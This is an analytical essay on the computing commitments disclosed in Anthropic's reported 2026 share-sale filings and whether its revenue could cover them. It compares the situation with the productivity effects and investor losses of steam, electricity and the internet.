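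None of these counts measures retention, the share of customers or spending that a company keeps from one year to the next. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, whom Fried also quotes, saw Anthropic's fast growth, high margins and operating profit as a simple case for a very high valuation. One of his arguments against it was that nothing guaranteed customers would stay. Anthropic must pay its computing suppliers minimum amounts for years ahead, even if customers leave and it doesn't use the capacity.

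## The computing commitments and the argument for them

Between late September and mid-November 2026, published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments rose from $518 billion to just over $900 billion. Some of the rise came from new contracts, but a lot of it came from people counting different things.

The $518 billion figure comes from the leaked draft and covers cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations. The Korea Times's "in coming year" should read "in coming years", as it does in Gruber's copy. Anthropic had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, according to Wang, so it could not have planned to pay $518 billion within a year. According to its later filings, payments due over twelve months were about $70 billion.

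### Why the totals differ

Details of a later draft leaked in October. In *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill*, Michael Parekh (2026) put the total at up to $750 billion, but this included up to $150 billion for deals Anthropic was still negotiating.

In the public filing of October 26, Anthropic named its main contracts but left the overall total blank, so readers added up the contracts themselves and included different ones. Huxiu counted more than $530 billion over eight to ten years for computing services and equipment leases. Fortune's Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted $475 billion for cloud services alone. Of this, $389.9 billion was for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI subsidiary), and most of the rest was apparently for two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda.

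The other totals can be roughly derived from Kahn's. Anthropic is also leasing about $161 billion of equipment from the chip company Broadcom, which brings the sum to $636 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, by another Fortune writer, Tully (2026), gives a similar figure of $630 billion for seven contracts. Anthropic expected to buy a further $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity later, which would bring the sum to between $761 billion and $786 billion. This is probably how Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, and Mowshowitz arrived at roughly $800 billion.

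The "$441 billion asterisk" in Tully's headline is 70 percent of his $630 billion. He found that Anthropic can't cancel that share of the seven contracts, so it has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The $441 billion is already included in the larger totals.

Anthropic gave its own total, $895.4 billion, when it amended the filing on November 2. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this covers purchase commitments and leases, including ones signed after September 30, and that "substantially all" of it is for computing and infrastructure. A second amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that half of it falls before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

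| Source of the total | Billions of dollars | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaked draft, September | 518 | Cloud, computing and infrastructure, "in coming years" |
| Later draft, October | Up to 750 | Includes up to 150 still in negotiation |
| October filing, Huxiu's count | More than 530 | Services and leases over 8 to 10 years |
| October filing, Tully's count | 630 | Seven contracts, of which 441 non-cancellable |
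| October filing, Parekh's count | About 800 | Probably includes estimated later purchases |
| Amendment of November 2 | 895.4 | Purchase commitments and leases |
| Amendment of November 10 | 900.9 | The same, with payments to 2045 |

The difference between $800 billion and $895 billion therefore doesn't measure how much Anthropic signed for in a week. The November total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). If Anthropic pays both, the bill will exceed $1 trillion. The additional amount looks like a larger version of the estimate for later purchases that Parekh's figure seems to include.

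### Who the money goes to

In *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Zinner (2026) went through the contracts in the October filing and noted how Anthropic could get out of them. The table adds the higher Google figure from November and the conditions on the smaller cloud companies.

| Supplier | Billions of dollars | Runs to | Way out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google (cloud) | At least 121.3 | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
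| Amazon | At least 110.0 | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | May 2033 | Serious breach, or for capacity never delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to 120.5 | 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About 161 | Five-year leases | None reported |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to 86 | Not reported | Part lapses if Lambda fails to secure its site |

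Anthropic's firmest commitments are to the three large cloud companies. It must spend a minimum amount with each of them "regardless of actual usage", for a total of $276.2 billion. Under the Google and Amazon contracts, it must make up any shortfall, with some exceptions. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, as Sean (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, so a delay in opening a data center also delays payment.

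SpaceXAI's contract is very different. Anthropic would pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Either company can leave after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic would pay the full $120.5 billion only if both stayed to the end. Kahn's figure of "at least" $389.9 billion includes that full amount, so it isn't a minimum.

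In November, Anthropic also disclosed that about $213.8 billion of its commitments had termination rights or depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculated that nearly all of this money falls due after September 2027. Running short of capacity is a bigger risk for Anthropic than the cost of these contracts, because it won't have to pay for capacity that never arrives. SpaceXAI could give notice months before replacement capacity is ready, and a supplier that couldn't borrow might never build it.

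Several suppliers are also lending Anthropic money or buying its shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom will finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent through notes, with 9 percent interest that is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic deferred $10 billion of rent this way for five years, it would owe about $15.4 billion. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but it can defer the funding tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them, which is when Anthropic would need the money most.

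Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on Anthropic's expansion. That seems right for the first year, since Anthropic had $131.65 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. The smaller suppliers may have a harder time. On October 25, Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies that rely on AI data centers for their revenue, and he predicted that many small cloud companies would fail. (He sells computing to Anthropic in competition with them, so he isn't a neutral witness.)

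### The argument for ordering so much

The case for the spending has five steps. Anthropic states some of them in the filing, and the others are inferred because the argument doesn't work without them.

1. More computing makes better models. (Inferred, mostly from what Anthropic spends on research.)
2. Better models win more work. (Implied in the filing.)
3. Anthropic has to order capacity well before it needs it. (Stated.)
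4. If it orders too little, it loses the race. (Partly stated.)
5. The market is large enough to repay the cost. (Inferred.)

Anthropic combines the first two steps in a passage that Huxiu summarizes. It describes one loop in which growing use of Claude helps to improve it, and another in which that use brings in money for more research. These loops justify buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips only if the research needs computing more than it needs other things, such as clever researchers.

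Anthropic has a reason to expect this. As Claude does more of the research, adding chips increasingly adds research labor too. In the November amendment, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Still, buying more computing doesn't guarantee a better product. Anthropic spent 77 percent more on computing in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, during what Mowshowitz considered a rough patch for Claude's quality. The comparison is loose, because much of that computing served customers and a model released in one quarter reflects earlier training.

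The claim that Anthropic must order early is easier to check. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for chips that would start running in 2027, and called this part of a "disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure". Under a newer arrangement called Anthropic Direct, however, the company secures data center space first and puts off ordering the chips until its "specific compute needs are more certain". Chips and other equipment make up around 80 percent of a data center's cost, according to Tully, so for a $10 billion site, Anthropic might commit $2 billion early and decide on the other $8 billion later.

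Anthropic also bought a lot of computing at short notice. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on capacity under short-term commitments, more than half of its total spending on computing. It told investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than the same capacity under long contracts. So a company that orders too little can still buy more if spare capacity is available and it can afford the higher price.

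The filing's claim about losing the race is the narrower one that Mowshowitz reported, about getting AI to improve AI. Amodei linked the race to computing separately, at The New York Times's DealBook Summit in December 2025, when he said that a shortage of capacity could send customers to competitors.

At this step, the argument becomes hard to resist and somewhat dangerous. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX can reason the same way. If each of them orders enough computing to win, the industry will have ordered enough for several winners, and some of the companies that lose will still owe their suppliers.

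The comparison with earlier technologies is part of the argument that the market can repay the cost. According to Huxiu's Chinese summary, Anthropic expects AI to transform the economy faster and more deeply than those technologies did. The company is much more cautious about its own ability to pay. It tells investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects growth to slow.

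### Amodei on ordering too much

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has explained the danger of buying too much computing at least as clearly as his critics have. In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why Anthropic didn't spend more if he really expected a "country of geniuses" so soon. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reported that Amodei thought the technology could arrive within one or two years but was much less sure when the revenue would follow. He said it might take another year or two, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long.

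Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and Amodei said it was on course for around $10 billion in 2026. Two more years of tenfold growth would raise revenue to $1 trillion. Since a data center takes one or two years to build, a company that trusted the trend would have to order $1 trillion of computing straight away. But if revenue grew fivefold a year, it would reach only $250 billion, a quarter of the bill. Amodei thought even $800 billion in revenue would be too little to survive on, and that "there's no hedge on Earth" that could save him.

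He concluded that Anthropic should order less than the trend implied and accept that it might sometimes have to turn customers away. He also accused unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or spending recklessly because it sounded cool. At DealBook he had been more exact about the rule, saying Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so he expects growth to be higher about nine times in ten.

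The November figures broadly fit this account. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, only about a fourteenth of the $1 trillion a year that Amodei said he couldn't buy. Revenue was $33.2 billion in nine months, well above what he had described in February. Anthropic probably bought expensive short-term computing in the third quarter because it had been cautious about committing to more in advance.

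The later contracts may not have been made as carefully. The total nearly doubled from the September draft to the November amendments, although the drafts may have counted fewer things. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei told CNBC that it was difficult to predict how much computing Anthropic needed, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026).

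### What computing has cost so far

By Huxiu's calculation, Anthropic's spending on computing was 1,056 percent of its revenue in 2023. That ratio has since fallen a long way, though not in every quarter.

| Period | Revenue ($ billion) | Computing cost ($ billion) | Computing as share of revenue | Operating result ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 4.59 | 7.33 | 160% | −8.06 |
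| First quarter 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 72% | −1.67 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | 48% | +0.97 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 58% | −0.57 |

Huxiu reported that computing cost 48 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, but that figure is for the second quarter alone. Huxiu's figures for the half-year, $8.945 billion of computing cost and $16.286 billion of revenue, give 55 percent, which agrees with Zinner.

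(These totals also cast doubt on a figure from Fortune, which put computing for research alone at $9.7 billion in the first half. That is more than Anthropic's entire computing cost for the period, so the $9.7 billion probably covers all its research spending, including salaries.)

Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. Gruber had argued in September that Anthropic was selling computing at a loss and that its costs were growing even faster than its revenue. But in the first half of 2026, revenue was fourteen times what it had been a year earlier, while computing costs were less than four times as high.

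Part of the improvement may be hard to repeat, though. Zinner reports that Anthropic attributes the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already ordered. When a company orders computing in advance, its bill changes little if revenue turns out higher or lower than expected. If Anthropic had taken in $8 billion in the second quarter instead of $11.56 billion, the same computing would have cost it 70 percent of revenue, and it would have lost more than $2 billion.

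Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, losing $567 million. It blamed the loss mainly on short-term computing and $2 billion of donation-matching charges. Without the donation-matching charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The extra cost of short-term computing is harder to estimate, because Anthropic gave no price for the same capacity under a long contract. It expects to replace this capacity with cheaper computing as its own sites open, so the share could well fall again if they open on time.

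### How much revenue the commitments need

The $895 billion in computing commitments averages about $99 billion a year over nine years. If computing took 48 percent of revenue, as it did in the second quarter, Anthropic would need about $207 billion of revenue a year, or around 0.7 percent of the reported $30 trillion market.

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so its revenue would have to triple to reach $207 billion. That is a lot of growth, but it doesn't require AI to change the economy more than electricity did. Apple and Amazon each take in more than $207 billion already, in a world economy growing at an ordinary pace. Anthropic's own forecast for 2028 is only slightly lower, at $190 billion to $200 billion.

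The task is harder than it looks from the small percentage. At 5 cents for each dollar of wages, Claude would have to do work that people would be paid about $4 trillion to do. The commitments depend on a sizable part of the vision coming true, though not all of it, and the lower prices fall, the larger that part has to be.

The schedule in the November 10 amendment runs to 2045 and puts half of the cost in the first four years or so, so assuming nine equal payments is also a simplification. Payments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030.

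| Period | Committed cost per year ($ billion) | Revenue needed per year if computing takes 48% ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 71 | 147 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 117 | 244 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 30 | 62 |

Spending in a single year may be well above the averages. If $160 billion came due in 2030 alone, Anthropic would need $333 billion of revenue that year. The low figure for the years after 2030 will probably rise. Mowshowitz said of the October total, "They will need more," and a company that stopped buying chips would soon be selling out-of-date models.

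Slower growth matters more than the schedule. Cape Fear Advisors calculated two revenue paths for the four quarters after September 2026. If revenue keeps growing by 47 percent a quarter, Anthropic would take in $193.6 billion over the year, and the $70.7 billion in payments due that year would be 37 percent of revenue. If the growth rate instead keeps falling as steeply as it did between the second and third quarters, revenue would level off at about $21 billion a quarter and total $81.7 billion for the year. The payments would then be 87 percent of revenue.

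Anthropic could survive a year like that. If its other costs, excluding donations, stayed at their third-quarter level of about $23 billion a year, it would be about $12 billion short. But if revenue stayed at $84 billion a year while the computing bill rose to $117 billion, the shortfall would grow to $56 billion a year. By the end of 2030, the shortfalls would total nearly $200 billion. Tully expected Anthropic to have well over $200 billion in reserve after the share sale, so it would enter 2031 with most of that money gone.

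This rough calculation leaves out things that would help, such as conditional contracts that lapse and loans from suppliers. It also assumes that revenue stops growing but does not fall. If a price war halved revenue, the shortfall would be close to $100 billion a year, and $200 billion would last about two years.

At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, Kahn reported. That is less than a sixth of what it must pay its suppliers in the year after September. Anthropic is trying to close the gap by offering cheaper tokens to companies that sign non-cancelable contracts for several years, which makes its revenue safer but somewhat smaller.

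### The training delay of November 30

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay is at least six weeks, until January, and is meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment.

The delay shouldn't reduce the commitments. Anthropic owes the cloud minimums whether it trains a model in December or January, and a change in its own plans doesn't let it cancel. At the third quarter's rate, it spends about $4.6 billion on computing in six weeks, only part of which would have gone into this training run. It can use the chips freed by the delay to serve customers, and perhaps buy less of the expensive short-term capacity.

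Revenue is less certain. Amodei also said that Anthropic would not make new frontier models generally available until its filters against misuse improved. A delay of a few weeks would have little effect on the accounts, but if rivals released better models during a long pause, Anthropic could lose customers while its bills stayed the same.

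## What industrialization, electricity and the internet did for growth and for investors

One way to measure "more profoundly" is by how much a technology added to the yearly growth of output per worker, how long the increase took to arrive, and how many years it lasted. Economic historians have estimated most of this for steam, electricity and computing. These technologies added less to yearly growth than most people would guess, and the increases came decades after the inventions.

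Economists call all of these general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in the 1990s for technologies that many industries use, that keep improving for a long time, and that make their users' own research more productive. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) quotes their remark that such technologies work by "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions". For example, a factory owner who bought electric motors saved some fuel, but the larger gain came from redesigning the factory, and someone had to invent the new design first.

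The label "general-purpose technology" is a poor guide to the size of a technology's economic effect. Economists have also applied it to lasers, mass production and chemical engineering, and David and Wright worry that history may be too short for so many revolutions. AI could easily qualify as a general-purpose technology and still change the economy less than electricity did.

### Britain's slow industrial revolution

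Historians usually date the industrial revolution in Britain from the 1760s to the 1830s. Forty years ago, the standard estimate was that total factor productivity, the part of growth not explained by more labor and capital, rose by 1.3 percent a year between 1801 and 1830. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, puts the rate at 0.19 percent. Most of the revision comes from work by Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley in the 1980s and early 1990s. They found that earlier researchers had adjusted incomes for inflation with an unsuitable price index and so greatly overestimated growth.

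Crafts's estimates in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* put growth in output per head at 0.31 percent a year from 1700 to 1760 and 0.35 percent from 1780 to 1801. At 0.35 percent, output per head takes about 200 years to double. Newer data in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) are similar, with output per worker only 25 percent higher in 1830 than in 1770, the year after James Watt patented his steam engine. From 1830 to 1860, output per worker grew by 0.92 percent a year, about two and a half times as fast.

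The famous inventions affected only a small part of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed 13.4 percent of British workers, and farming and most services had changed little.

Steam also took a long time to become cheap. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, reports that Britain had 160,000 steam horsepower in 1830, no more than it got from water wheels. Steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. A job that took 30 pounds of coal before Watt took 12.5 with his engine, about 5 with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century, and 2 by the early twentieth. High pressure needed better boilers, which textile mills could not get until the 1840s, and engineers did not properly understand why it saved coal until physicists had worked out a theory of heat. In a typical textile mill, one horsepower cost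 about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and £8 by 1870.

Crafts measured steam's effect by growth accounting. Between 1850 and 1870, income from steam engines made up about 1.2 percent of national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives the additional engines' contribution to growth, 0.06 percentage points a year. The falling cost of steam power added another 0.06 points, and railways, measured the same way, added 0.26. Steam therefore contributed 0.38 points a year at its peak, some 80 years after Watt's patent, up from 0.02 between 1800 and 1830.

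These figures leave out spillovers, such as the advantage of building factories close together in a city once they no longer need a river for power. Crafts thinks spillovers were negligible before 1850 but perhaps much larger afterwards. If so, steam added more to growth than these figures show, but the extra growth came after 1850.

Steam was only one part of industrialization, which mattered so much because growth continued. According to the Economics Observatory, Britain's trend growth peaked at 1.25 percent a year in the mid-nineteenth century. Even that modest rate multiplies income by twelve over 200 years, and British income per person has risen more than tenfold since 1800. The Hoover Institution notes that the vast majority of the world's people lived in extreme poverty in the early nineteenth century, compared with fewer than 10 percent today.

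Some of this growth began before industrialization. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) finds no trend growth in output per person before the 1660s and then two accelerations, one before the industrial revolution and one after it. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates that English productivity grew by 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. It attributes much of the faster output growth in the industrial revolution to the declining importance of land, whose supply is hard to increase.

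### Sixty years of slow wage growth

Most British workers gained little from the early decades of industrialization. Allen (2009) found in *Engels' pause* that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, the real wage grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 percent compared with 90 percent.

Allen argues that wages lagged at first because the new technology needed a lot of capital, which was scarce. This pushed up the return on capital from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved part of their profits and invested them, and wages caught up only after the country had accumulated enough machines and buildings to use the technology fully.

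Crafts disputes much of this. He recalculated the rise in output per worker from Allen's own sources and got 39 percent. He also argued that Allen had used the wrong prices to calculate labor's share of national income. Comparing wages with the price of food and rent shows how well workers live, but calculating their share of output requires the price of everything the country produces. On that basis, labor's share rose from about 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44 percent. The owners of businesses gained mainly at the expense of landowners. Crafts concludes that this period is not a precedent for AI taking income away from workers.

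They agree that the average worker's purchasing power rose slowly for several decades. Bouscasse and colleagues blame rapid population growth, which would have held wages down with or without machines.

The technology itself hurt some workers. Machine spinning made thread cheap and plentiful, so the number of people weaving it by hand grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. After the power loom arrived, their pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and only 43,000 of them were left by 1850. A hand weaver who started work in 1805 would have seen pay fall by almost three-quarters within 25 years, while the economy grew.

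### The railway shares of the 1840s

The investors who backed steam most heavily bought railway shares. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, paid its shareholders nearly 10 percent a year, and by 1845 many people wanted shares in similar railways. They could buy with a small deposit and pay the rest as the line was built. If an investor put down £2 on a £20 share, a £2 rise in the price doubled that money, but the company could still demand the other £18.

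British railway shares roughly doubled in price between early 1843 and the summer of 1845. As the companies called in the money shareholders still owed on their shares, many had to sell, and by 1850 the shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value. About a third of the lines Parliament approved were never built.

The other lines were very useful. By 1855, Crafts reports, Britain's railway capital equaled 30 percent of a year's national output. Trains ran about 60 million miles a year in the early 1850s and 200 million by the mid-1870s. Railways made their largest contribution to growth between 1850 and 1870, just after the crash. The people who bought at the top of the market were right that railways would change the country, but passengers and shippers got most of the benefit. In the late nineteenth century, British railways earned only about 4 percent a year on the capital invested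 in them.

### Electric motors in old factories

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. The table combines figures from David and Wright with those in Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). The figure for 1899 comes from Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which made this history well known among economists.

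| Year | Electric motors' share of US factory power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1889 | About 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | Just under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electricity went from a curiosity to the main source of factory power, but output per hour grew by only 28 percent, compared with 72 percent over the next ten years.

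David's explanation starts with factories before electricity, where one large steam engine or water wheel turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the ceiling. Leather belts connected the shaft to the machines below. According to Devine, the whole system ran all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop an entire factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of where the work needed to go next.

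Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Many owners later divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. They could get rid of the shafts altogether only when each machine had its own motor.

After that, they could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved through the building without doubling back. The walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, so new factories could be light, single-story buildings. Managers could also alter one department without stopping the rest. These changes let factories produce more with the same buildings and equipment, so output per unit of capital rose in the 1920s after falling for forty years.

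David and Wright give two main reasons why this took so long. Electricity from regional power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. Most factories also had working steam or water power already, and it didn't pay to tear down a serviceable building for a better layout. Many owners waited until they needed a new factory anyway, and the 1920s were a good time to build.

The effect on manufacturing was large. Total factor productivity growth in the sector rose from 0.2 percent a year between 1909 and 1919 to 5.3 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, with faster growth in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Across the whole private economy, total factor productivity rose by about 22 percent in the 1920s, or 2 percent a year, because farms and shops changed much less than factories.

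Electricity can't account for all of that. The United States had closed off mass immigration from Europe, and real hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, so employers had a strong reason to use labor more efficiently. Ford's assembly line was spreading at the same time. David and Wright think these changes reinforced one another.

Japan and Britain offer a partial check on the American figures. In Japanese manufacturing, total factor productivity growth rose from 2.2 percent a year to 4.3 percent in the 1920s, then fell back. In British manufacturing, it rose from 0.6 percent before the First World War to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937. These increases of about two points in Japan and one in Britain came as factories electrified, as did the five-point increase in the United States. Part of the American increase was probably a recovery from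 wartime delays in building new factories. Japan and Britain also electrified quickly, because they could copy what American engineers had spent decades working out.

A longer period gives a more conservative estimate of electricity's effect. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine, 1982) reports that output per unit of labor and capital in the whole US economy grew by 1.3 percent a year from 1889 to 1919 and by 2.1 percent a year from 1919 to 1957. That increase of 0.8 percentage points includes the effects of cars, better management and other innovations, so electricity must have contributed less than that.

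### Samuel Insull's companies

The regional networks that made electricity cheap needed a lot of money, and much of it came through holding companies, which owned shares in local utilities. Samuel Insull, who started as Edison's secretary and went on to run Chicago's electricity supply, was the best-known builder of such companies. By 1930 his companies produced about an eighth of the country's power.

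State regulators limited what a local utility could earn, so promoters increased the return to shareholders by borrowing. Insull did this through several layers of holding companies. Suppose a holding company buys $100 of utility shares with $80 of borrowed money and $20 of its own. If the shares rise by 20 percent, it doubles its money, and if they fall by 20 percent, it has nothing left. If a second holding company buys that $20 stake with $16 of borrowed money and $4 of its own, a 4 percent fall in the original shares wipes out its $4.

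After the stock market crash of 1929, the shares fell by far more than 4 percent. Insull's main holding companies collapsed in 1932, and hundreds of thousands of small investors lost their savings. Most of the local utilities survived, and people in Chicago still had electric light. Debt ruined Insull's shareholders even though, unlike the railway investors, they had bought when the technology was already raising productivity rapidly.

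### Computers, the internet and a ten-year surge

Economists usually measure the internet together with computers, software and telephone equipment, because firms buy and use them together. Crafts compared these technologies in the United States with steam in Britain, using the same method for both.

| Period | Technology | Contribution to growth in output per worker (points a year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
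| 1800–1830 | Steam, Britain | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | Steam, Britain | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | Steam, Britain | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | Steam, Britain | 0.21 |
| 1974–1990 | Computing, United States | 0.68 |
| 1991–1995 | Computing, United States | 0.87 |
| 1996–2001 | Computing, United States | 1.79 |

(The US figures are for businesses outside farming. In his 2020 paper, Crafts gives slightly higher figures for steam after 1850: 0.41 points and then 0.31.)

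By this measure, computing contributed more in each of its periods than steam did at its peak. In total, steam raised British output per worker by 22 to 28 percent between 1830 and 1910, and computing raised American output per worker by roughly 30 percent between 1974 and 2001. Part of the difference arises because US statisticians adjust for improvements in computer quality, but Crafts estimates that this explains only about 0.2 percentage points a year. He warned in 2003 that nobody could yet know how long computing's effect would last.

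The surge ended soon afterwards. Before the surge, US output per hour had grown by about 1.5 percent a year since the 1970s. According to the economist Chad Syverson, it grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3 percent a year in the following decade, even as smartphones, online shopping and social media spread to nearly everybody and changed how people spent their days.

The best starting point for the delay isn't obvious, but I would count from the first microprocessor, which went on sale in 1971. That gives about 25 years. Counting from the web browser, which dates from the early 1990s, gives almost no delay, but much of the early surge came from making computers and their parts more cheaply, which didn't depend on the web.

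### Fiber that someone else used

In the late 1990s, telephone companies and new rivals borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable. They relied on a widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow almost 2,000-fold at the claimed rate, compared with about eightfold at the actual rate. Engineers also learned to send many colors of light down one fiber, so each cable could carry far more than its owners had planned.

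By 2001 the companies were using only a few percent of the fiber they had laid, and prices for capacity had collapsed. Global Crossing, whose network linked several continents and whose stock had once been worth more than $40 billion, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, after admitting a huge accounting fraud, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5 percent of Global Crossing for $250 million, and its old shareholders got nothing.

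Cheap capacity was very good for companies that needed to move a lot of data. Google bought unused fiber in the mid-2000s, YouTube started in 2005, and Netflix began streaming films in 2007. The cable companies were right that people would eventually want this much capacity, but they had borrowed as if people would want it by 2001, and their debts came due before demand caught up.

Even investors who chose a winner could pay too much for it. Amazon's shares lost more than 90 percent of their value between late 1999 and late 2001 and took until 2009 to recover. Those who held on made large gains, but most buyers of internet shares in 1999 had not picked Amazon. The Nasdaq index fell 78 percent from its March 2000 peak and didn't return to that level for fifteen years.

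### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow complained that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David wrote his article on electric motors partly in response. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* adds that a new technology can seem to hurt productivity at first, because firms spend money and effort learning to use it before they have anything extra to sell.

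Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 tables a day. It takes 10 of them off production to redesign the workshop around a new machine, and output falls to 90 tables a day. Statisticians count the tables but not the new design, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. When the redesign is finished, all 100 workers return to production and make 120 tables a day. Measured productivity rises 33 percent from its low point, although the real improvement is 20 percent. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

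The three economists estimated that, with the hidden investment connected to computers and software included, US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures showed.

In its early years, a J-curve looks just like failure. If productivity stays flat after firms adopt a technology, they may be building something that will raise productivity later, or the technology may not be much use. To find out, one has to look inside the firms, for instance at whether they are reorganizing work or only adding a new tool to the old arrangement, as the mill at Taftville did.

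A slow start can also have a simpler cause. Steam started slowly mainly because early engines were expensive to run, and reorganizing the mills would not have fixed that. Electric motors, by contrast, worked well long before most factories made good use of them. A technology that improves quickly avoids the delay that held back steam, but businesses may still take a long time to use it well.

### What innovators kept

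Shareholders need to know how much of a technology's benefit its makers keep as profit, called value capture. In a 2004 working paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2 percent of the benefit from 1948 to 2001. Almost all the rest went to customers through lower prices. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept only a tiny part.

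Nordhaus assumed that an innovation lowers the cost of making something, and that innovators keep whatever savings they don't pass on through lower prices. He compared productivity growth with profits to see how much of the savings businesses had kept. He estimated that they kept about 7 percent at first, and that competition then eroded this share by around 20 percent a year.

Suppose an invention saves society $100 every year, forever. Its makers earn $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second, and less than $1 by the tenth, while customers keep benefiting. At a discount rate of 9 percent a year, used because money later is worth less than money now, the makers' profits come to 2.2 percent of the total value.

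Nordhaus's estimate of 2.2 percent is an average over a whole economy, so it can't predict one company's profits. Microsoft and Google surely kept a far larger share of the value they created, and many other innovators lost money. His data also end in 2001, before a few technology companies became the most profitable in the world. Because he worked from overall productivity growth, his figure covers factory owners' own improvements as well as the motors they bought. The motor makers may have kept a larger or smaller share of the value their motors created.

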